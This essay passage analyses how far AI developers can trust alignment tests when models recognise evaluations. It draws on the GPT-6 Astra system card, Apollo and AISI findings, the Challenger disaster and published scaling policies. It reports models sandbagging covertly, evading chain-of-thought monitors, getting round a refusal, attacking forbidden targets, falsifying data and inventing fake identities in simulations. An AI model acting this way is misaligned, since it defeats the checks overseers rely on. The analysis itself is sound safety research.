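| All six | 5% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith and Thorstad differ by a factor of 400 on the premise about alignment, but they also disagree about much else. If Thorstad adopted Carlsmith's 40% for that premise, his overall estimate would rise only to about 0.009%. Carlsmith later raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%.

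Thorstad's 0.1% is unusually low. Ten reviewers, including him, gave a probability for the premise as stated. Their median was 57.5%, and the next lowest estimate was Ben Garfinkel's 15%. This isn't a survey of expert opinion, and Carlsmith warns that most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it. One anonymous reviewer put the premise at 80% but the total at 2%, largely because they expected smaller failures to prompt people to fix the problem in time. So a developer can believe that alignment is very hard and still be fairly relaxed about the outcome.

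Thorstad understands what alignment requires. He distinguishes between knowing and caring, and he discusses systems that behave well in training and badly elsewhere, but he expects these problems to stay small. Even Carlsmith thought the premise was more likely than not to be false. He suspected that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems. He would therefore have found it reasonable in 2021 for a developer to predict that it would probably manage these problems. But a developer who concludes that its system must be aligned because it is so helpful is making a mistake, even if the system turns out to be safe.

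A developer also has to decide what to do when well-informed people disagree this much. If it thought Thorstad was 90% likely to be right and Carlsmith 10%, it should give the premise a probability of about 4%, 40 times Thorstad's figure. That is enough to justify looking hard for misalignment, though it isn't the chance that any particular system is misaligned.

### How hard do developers say alignment is?

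In public statements from 2025 and 2026, leading developers mostly treat alignment as unsolved. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them reliably, and that doing so would take more technical work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in April 2025, proposes training models to be aligned, and also monitoring and restricting them in case that training fails.

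Opinions at Anthropic vary on how hard alignment is. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. He thought existing models were fairly well aligned, but that the hardest parts of the problem, such as supervising systems more capable than their overseers, had yet to arrive. Two months later his colleague Jan Leike wrote that alignment wasn't solved but increasingly looked solvable. Dario Amodei took a middle position in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also from January 2026. Like Thorstad, he thinks the usual argument that AI will seek power rests on too many hidden assumptions to prove anything. But he considers dangerous misalignment a real possibility that developers need to work against.

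Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, comes closer to one of the four mistakes. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said the most important thing for AI safety was for AI to be "maximally truth-seeking". An honest system would be easier to oversee, because it would tell people what it was trying to do. But a system could seek the truth about everything, including what people want, without caring about people.

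Apart from Musk, the people who made these statements seem to understand the problem. But the statements are general enough to leave developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI's rule, for example, covers only superintelligent systems, so it allows the company to release any model it considers less capable than that. Someone at the company still has to judge how capable and how well aligned each new model is, mainly by testing it.

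## When can a developer trust its own tests?

When a new system passes a test meant to catch misalignment, the developer's confidence that the system is aligned should depend on how many of the developer's candidate systems are misaligned, how often aligned systems pass the test, and how often misaligned ones do.

Imagine 1,000 candidate systems, of which 200 are misaligned. If aligned systems pass 95% of the time, 760 of the 800 aligned ones get through. If misaligned systems pass only 10% of the time, 20 of the 200 get through as well. So 20 of the 780 systems that pass are misaligned, and a pass cuts the risk from 20% to about 2.6%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

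risk after a pass = (0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

Now suppose that half of the 200 misaligned systems recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so they pass as often as aligned systems do. Of these 100 systems, 95 pass, along with 10 of the other 100. The chance that a passing system is misaligned is then about 12%. If all the misaligned systems recognise the test, that chance stays at 20%, so the developer learns nothing from a pass.

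| Misaligned systems that recognise the test | Systems that pass, out of 1,000 | Misaligned systems among them | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Half | 865 | 105 | 12% |
| All | 950 | 190 | 20% |

The developer can see how many systems pass its tests, but not how many of those are misaligned. If it judged its work by the pass rate, the work would look best under a test that caught no misaligned systems.

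In the earlier example, a developer with no rival considered a disaster ten times as bad as success was good, so it would release a system at any risk below 9%. If that developer thinks that no system recognises its test when half of the misaligned ones do, it will estimate the risk at 2.6% when it is actually 12%, and release a system that it should have kept by its own standard.

More tests of the same kind may not help much if misaligned systems recognise them. If none do, a second test reduces the risk from 2.6% to about 0.3%. If half of the misaligned systems recognise every test, a second test only reduces the risk from 12.1% to 11.2%, and a hundred more would not get it below 11.1%.

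Retraining a system until it passes also makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose each round of retraining leaves a misaligned system's aims unchanged but gives it a fresh 10% chance of passing. If the developer allows up to five attempts, 41% of misaligned systems eventually pass, as do nearly all aligned ones. The chance that a system that passes is misaligned is then about 9%, even if no system recognises that it is being tested.

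### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, encountered this problem in September 2025. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that mattered to the task. In controlled tests, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

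The drop was thirtyfold, but the researchers warned that the models may also have become better at recognising tests. The same drop would appear whether the models had lost their inclination to scheme or had learned to behave when tested, so it is poor evidence for either explanation over the other. A few serious failures also remained, so the training hadn't removed the problem even under test conditions.

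A capable aligned system would probably notice tests, just as an honest student recognises an exam, so recognising a test isn't a sign of bad aims. An aligned system would pass whether or not it noticed the test, but its good behaviour would look the same as that of a misaligned system that had noticed.

### GPT-6 Astra behaves better and reveals less

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on how it tested the model, contains encouraging results and reasons to doubt them.

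One benchmark tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in realistic office software, including email, web browsers and sales tools. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions gave the models chances to do things the user wouldn't want, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often each model caused a misaligned outcome.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
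| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Leaking data | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with default instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The last row is closest to what users would experience, because they get those instructions by default. The improvement in that row is smaller, though still large.

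Astra also did better than Sol in tests of whether it respects limits. In one test, after an automated reviewer refused a request from the model, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems, like those involved in the Hugging Face incident, and left a tempting target outside the task. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI wrote the refusal test after it had finished training Astra and didn't build any training exercises to imitate the hacking test, so it is less likely that Astra had simply learned the right answers. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero in these tests doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

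Astra is also harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can check it for signs of trouble. Astra's reasoning contains fewer such signs than Sol's did, mostly because Astra writes less. Astra also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI asked several models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

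The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar difference. It also estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems before, which would inflate Astra's result.

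This could undermine tests of what a model can do, as well as tests of how it behaves. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly to seem less capable. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

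OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are mainly evidence of what it can do, not of what it would do without being told to. In sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still caught it almost every time. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In the hacking test, however, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the forbidden target but didn't ask it to hide anything. Even so, the monitor caught fewer attacks when OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

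### Fewer warnings, or fewer problems?

The loss of monitorability makes some of the good news about Astra's behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

The gap is too big to be luck. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' chains of thought, so a model whose chain of thought revealed less might be flagged less often without behaving any better. This could explain the whole gap only if the monitor were less than half as likely to detect Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. That seems unlikely, especially since the office benchmark, which measured outcomes, showed an even bigger improvement. But less revealing chains of thought could easily explain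 part of the gap.

Astra also seemed to recognise the test more often, mentioning it in its reasoning in 9.6% of the Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is only partly reassuring, because it excludes only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less than Sol does.

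Apollo Research had three days to examine a nearly finished version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short time it had, Apollo decided that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, since a misaligned Astra might have done about as well.

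OpenAI was more confident. It acknowledged that monitoring had become less reliable, but said it was comfortable releasing Astra because its alignment tests showed the model respected restrictions better than Sol did. OpenAI was therefore relying more on these tests just when there was more reason to doubt them. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts most of OpenAI's claims about Astra but questions whether some of the model's better behaviour is good news or a warning sign.

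Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra was sabotaging its own work on safety tasks it didn't like. His opinion deserves some weight because of his job, but it isn't a measurement. AISI looked for sabotage of safety research in a simulated AI company and found none.

Astra probably behaves better than Sol in offices and coding projects like the ones OpenAI simulated, which matters to customers. But a developer can learn much less from these results about what Astra would do with a real opportunity to gain power.

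### What changes after release

An accurate test can also soon become outdated. Customers give a model new tools, longer tasks and access to accounts that the developer never tried, and they run many copies of it, which may encounter each other. OpenAI's simulation used its own employees' coding tasks. OpenAI says the simulation is a better guide to the risks of internal use than to the safety of the public release, because the public uses the model for different work.

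Developers change their products too. On 29 September, less than four weeks after publishing the system card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has more chances to encounter an unusual situation than a chatbot that answers one question. In the same month, OpenAI revised some of Astra's health scores because it had set up those tests incorrectly, and updated some of its alignment tests.

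Even if nothing changes, a model does far more work after release than any developer can test. The monitor flagged no actions by Astra or Sol at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if something doesn't happen in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 54,218 tasks, that is about one in 18,000. A model that did a million tasks a day could therefore take such an action up to 55 times a day and still be consistent with the test results.

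One remedy is to keep monitoring the model after release, and OpenAI now does this automatically whenever outside users let Astra use tools. Most of the alignment tests also left out the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products, so failure rates in real use should be lower. But monitoring depends on being able to tell what the model is doing, which became harder with Astra.

### Evidence with different weaknesses

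A developer that doubts its own tests can look for evidence that doesn't fail in the same way. Suppose again that half of misaligned systems recognise behavioural tests, so a system that passes one still has a 12% chance of being misaligned. Passing a second behavioural test barely lowers that risk. Now suppose the developer has a mediocre method of another kind, which catches 60% of misaligned systems, whether or not they recognise tests, and wrongly rejects 5% of aligned ones. For a system that passes one behavioural test and this check, the risk falls to about 5.5%, because the check can catch systems that fooled the behavioural test.

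Interpretability might eventually provide such a method. Researchers in this field study a model's internal calculations instead of what it writes or does, and a misaligned system might have more trouble disguising those calculations. OpenAI's system card mentions monitoring a model's internal activity only as something the company is investigating. Such monitoring therefore did little to help OpenAI decide whether to release Astra, and we shouldn't assume that it would catch 60% of misaligned systems.

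Outside testing by AISI has already revealed a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's own hacking test had not. Outside testers don't profit from a release, and they may think of situations that didn't occur to the developer. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked the forbidden target. AISI set it difficult hacking challenges in a different simulation, where it seemed to have internet access by accident. There, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects that weren't part of the challenge. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. Among other things, it wrote malicious code for one of the projects and invented fake identities to deceive the developers, all within these simulations.

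Evaluation awareness also complicates this result. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was. If it attacked only because it believed nobody would get hurt, the test made it look worse than it is. But AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a test could still do real damage if it mistook a real environment for a test.

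Outside testers also depend on the developer for time and access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them, and it couldn't read Sol's at all. AISI didn't manage to test how easy Astra is to monitor when it works as an agent. Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in June and July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in most respects, while several other OpenAI models did worse than comparable Claude models. A competitor has the skills to test a model and a motive to find faults, but such an exchange would be hard to keep up in a bitter race.

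AISI's two sets of instructions show the value of varied tests. The failure rate was 0.4% with the explicit wording and 12% with the other, so a developer that had tried only one would have missed the difference. Realistic tests seem to help too. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test much less often in the replayed Codex tasks than in Apollo's constructed ones, although differences in method make the results hard to compare exactly.

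However, variety helps only if the tests have different weaknesses. If a model can tell that all of them are artificial, twenty tests are little better than one. OpenAI also used its own earlier models, including Sol, to grade or monitor some of Astra's tests, so a blind spot in those models could affect many results at once. Published tests may also end up in later models' training data. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong critique, speculates that Astra may have learned from a published paper that researchers like readable reasoning.

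### Ten careful developers

So far this section has covered a single developer with one set of tests. When several developers can each release a similar system, the world's safety depends on the judgement of the most optimistic one.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Even if every member wants only the common good, the group will take the action more often than it should if each acts on their own judgement, because one member who overrates the action is enough to make it happen. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

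Suppose a system's true risk of disaster is 30%. Each developer estimates the risk with an error whose standard deviation is 10 percentage points, and will deploy if its estimate is below 10%. A developer therefore deploys only if its estimate is more than two standard deviations too low, which happens about 2% of the time. But if ten developers make independent estimates, the chance that at least one of them deploys is about 21%.

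| Independent developers | Chance that at least one deploys, if each accepts up to 10% risk | If each accepts up to 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 40% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% |
| 30 | 50% | 99% |

The last column shows what might happen if competition led every developer to accept twice as much risk. But the curse can occur without competition. In the middle column, no developer is selfish, hurried or unusually bad at estimating risk, yet with thirty developers a bad deployment is as likely as not.

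Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse, a related problem in auctions. The winner is the bidder who valued the item most highly, so they have probably paid too much. Likewise, a developer ready to deploy when nine similar developers have refused should suspect that it has underestimated the risk.

If the ten developers shared their estimates and used the average, they would almost never make this mistake. Requiring one other developer to agree would reduce the chance of a bad deployment from 21% to about 2%. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group thinks instead of acting alone.

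*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly support this principle, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede. Plenty of useful discoveries came from people who ignored the consensus. This is a good argument for letting scientists publish unpopular theories, because others can correct the bad ones later. The argument is weaker for releasing a system that might permanently take control away from people, since nobody could undo that loss of control.

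Shared errors would change these results. If all ten developers relied on the same flawed test and reached the same estimate, the chance of a wrong deployment would be only 2%, but all ten would deploy together. A shared bias would be worse. If every developer's estimates were 10 points too low on average, the chance that at least one of the ten deployed would rise to 82%, the same as when they all accept 20% risk. If the bias were 20 points, they would deploy half the time even if they relied on the average of all their estimates. AI companies could share such errors because they train their models in similar ways, use some of the same outside testers and all have difficulty testing models that recognise tests. Pooling their estimates would help to correct one company's unusual optimism, but not a mistake they all make.

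### The *Challenger* launch

Pressure to meet a schedule can affect how people read evidence they already have. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had seen damage to these rings on earlier flights and suspected that cold weather made it worse.

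The night before the Challenger launch, managers discussed the forecast of 26°F with Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. They compared the temperatures of earlier flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they should have included the undamaged flights. Damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

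Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled, but that he wouldn't launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately for a few minutes. One of them, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company approved the launch.

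Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he and his colleagues normally had to prove that the motor would work, but this time they ended up trying to prove that it wouldn't, and couldn't. They had too little data on cold launches to prove either, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case. A company that asks its safety team to show that a model is dangerous, instead of asking its product team to show that it is safe, will release dangerous models more often on the same evidence.

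It is hard to say how much the schedule mattered that night. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against the launch, thought his managers were under a lot of pressure. Mason said that NASA's remarks, including one about not being able to launch until April, hadn't made much difference to him. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, saw a longer-running problem. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he argues that engineers often couldn't work fast enough to meet both the launch schedule and the original safety criteria, so people found apparently logical reasons to relax the criteria. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has warned of similarly distorted risk assessment in AI companies.

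Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. An official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might improve the failure rate to slightly better than 1 in 100 for each booster, but not to 1 in 1,000.

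NASA managers often treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety, and there had been 24 before the *Challenger* disaster. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79% on the engineers' estimate of the risk and over 99.9% on the managers', so the record barely favoured the managers' estimate. Similarly, an AI company that has released five models without a disaster would have had a 77% chance of that record even if every release had carried a 5% risk of one.

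Managers should have given the damaged O-rings more weight than the safe landings. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all. If a crack appears a third of the way through a beam when a new bridge carries its normal load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. Similarly, if an AI model breaks a rule, its training didn't work as intended, even if the model does little damage.

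The comparison with AI has limits. An O-ring performs the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it, so NASA could have learned much more from its evidence than a developer can learn from a model that recognises tests. NASA's most senior officials didn't know about Thiokol's objections, whereas OpenAI published its worries about monitoring Astra on the day it announced the release.

Feynman thought NASA handled the shuttle's software much better. A separate team tested it as a suspicious customer would and treated any mistake found at that stage as very serious, though it had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests, arguing that such expensive checks were unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

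## What have developers promised to do if a rival goes ahead?

A company can try to protect its safety checks from this kind of pressure by publishing its rules before it has a dangerous system. Anthropic was the first AI company to do so, in September 2023, and eleven others had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. These documents are unusually direct evidence about whether companies would knowingly deploy a dangerous system, because the people who wrote them had to decide what their company would do if its system looked dangerous and a rival was about to release a similar one.

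### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set out a series of safety levels, each with its own safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. For example, if a new model could help a biology student make a weapon and Anthropic had no reliable way to prevent this, the company would have had to hold the model back until it found one.

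Even this promise had an exception. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer, even one that wasn't clearly a bad actor, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

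Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that American politics had turned against regulation. It added that some of its planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. For example, the research institute RAND had concluded that nobody could currently achieve the level of security needed to keep out the most capable spies.

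Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also uses the replacement argument to explain why the company did not commit unilaterally. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

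The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ widely on misaligned systems. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Anthropic itself promises only to describe its systems, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports. It expects to meet the higher standard too, but won't guarantee it, because future systems may be able to detect and manipulate tests. That reason is honest, but if tests are going to become less reliable, a cautious company would also want a firm rule about what to do when they fail.

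Williams and Freund describe this as a change in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to begin with strict future safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic hasn't lowered any safeguards already in place.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the company's directors, the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report. In July it stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all regular staff and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead.

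### What Appendix A promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix on competitors. It describes three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
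| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

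A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It would do so if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI would also cross the threshold by helping to fit two years of normal AI progress into one. For example, if more computing power and better methods normally made models nine times more powerful each year, on some combined scale, two years would make them 81 times more powerful, so Anthropic would look for an 81-fold improvement in one year.

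The appendix doesn't cover the case people worry about most, in which Anthropic has a dangerous system and a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix leaves out, but it doesn't promise to pause.

The second promise is also easy to escape, because it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor can show strong safeguards. If Anthropic had four serious competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to do so, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could. As with the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof matters a lot. If Anthropic can't tell how far ahead it is or how careful its rivals are, neither promise to delay applies. This could happen often, because AI companies keep their newest models secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information and will have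 to use its best judgment.

Anthropic's policy also sets out a procedure for something close to knowing deployment. If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its rivals' systems pose that risk anyway, it must publish a report. The report must compare Anthropic with its competitors, give the benefits of continuing, and explain what Anthropic has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision. This is better than going ahead quietly, since the public would at least find out.

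Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. It can make a dangerous release look safer than it is. In the earlier example, company A's system added a substantial 18 percentage points to the risk from company B's. It would have added almost nothing only if it had displaced B's system or if both systems would fail in the same circumstances. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy by describing a case in which the company was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". Such cases are possible, but they require one of those two conditions, not just a careless rival.

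### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, and he describes it more as a fix for a bad design than as a response to competition. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, develop the idea of such policies. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give lawmakers tested rules to copy, and help people agree on how dangerous AI was. He says a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals.

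METR's original proposal had an escape clause. A company might continue its work in some scenarios if it thought that other developers' progress was creating unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to stop them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

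Karnofsky now thinks this clause relied on tests being much clearer than they are. It was meant for a company that had reached a threshold and could announce, based on its test results, that catastrophe was an immediate danger. Anthropic was instead in what he calls a grey zone, unable to show that the risk was either low or high. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that its models were safe. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that they were dangerous.

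He believes that a company that paused in the grey zone would probably look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire staff. For example, suppose a company estimates that its next model carries a 5% risk. This is fifty times the 0.1% limit in the earlier example, so a public-spirited company should hold the model back. But if it raised the alarm about twenty such models, about nineteen would be harmless, and people might stop listening.

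This is a good argument against relying on a pause to persuade others, but a weaker one for releasing the model, because a pause would avoid the 5% risk from the company's own model even if it persuaded no one.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. If staff had decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to meet strict security standards. He thought it could meet them in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down almost as much. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted its researchers to be able to say that a model was dangerous without shutting down the company.

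This seems to be his strongest point, because pressure to misjudge the risk can lead developers to deploy by mistake. Removing the penalty makes them less tempted to misjudge it, but an accurate judgment may then not change anything.

Karnofsky also doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma that companies could escape by trusting each other. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that a call for a slowdown carries more weight from a company that is winning. He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right one day, and keeps a private document on the circumstances that would call for one. But he doesn't trust anyone to do a good job of defining those circumstances in advance, so he opposes committing to such a pause.

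He wants to replace the old commitments with goals that are ambitious but achievable. He compares them to a runner's personal best, which can be more motivating than a world record the runner has no hope of breaking. A little evidence suggests this works. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of finding holes in its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. However, the goal concerned misuse rather than misalignment, and Anthropic didn't have to delay a model to meet it.

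### Broken promises

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, partly agrees with this. He thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, and says almost nobody wants it to pause just because it once said it would. His main complaint is that people relied on the promise, including when deciding whether to work for the company or support it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear. He has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version of the policy, accepts that the company and many of its staff, including himself, made the commitments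 sound firmer than they were, which he calls poor judgement.

Anthropic had also narrowed its rules in May 2025, the same month it activated its third safety level. It changed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't depend much on those few people. That may be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or just making it easier to meet.

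Mowshowitz's most important objection is that Anthropic may now be the first to pass a threshold. Under the second version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one or was about to. Now the mere possibility that a careless rival will follow can be enough to justify going ahead. He fears that companies will use this excuse for almost any release, and that Anthropic has encouraged its rivals to believe that cooperation is hopeless. He has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period when doing so significantly hurts the company.

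Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and later used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk its models added. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They think the third option was best, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

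They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have been embarrassing. They also suggest promises Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. Neither would reduce its lead much, so competition is a weak reason for leaving them out.

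### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an exception more like Anthropic's old one. If another developer produces a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

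The condition about overall risk matters most. In company A's position, OpenAI could truthfully say that its system was safer than its rival's, but releasing it would still meaningfully increase overall risk. If OpenAI applied its rule strictly, it could rarely use the exception.

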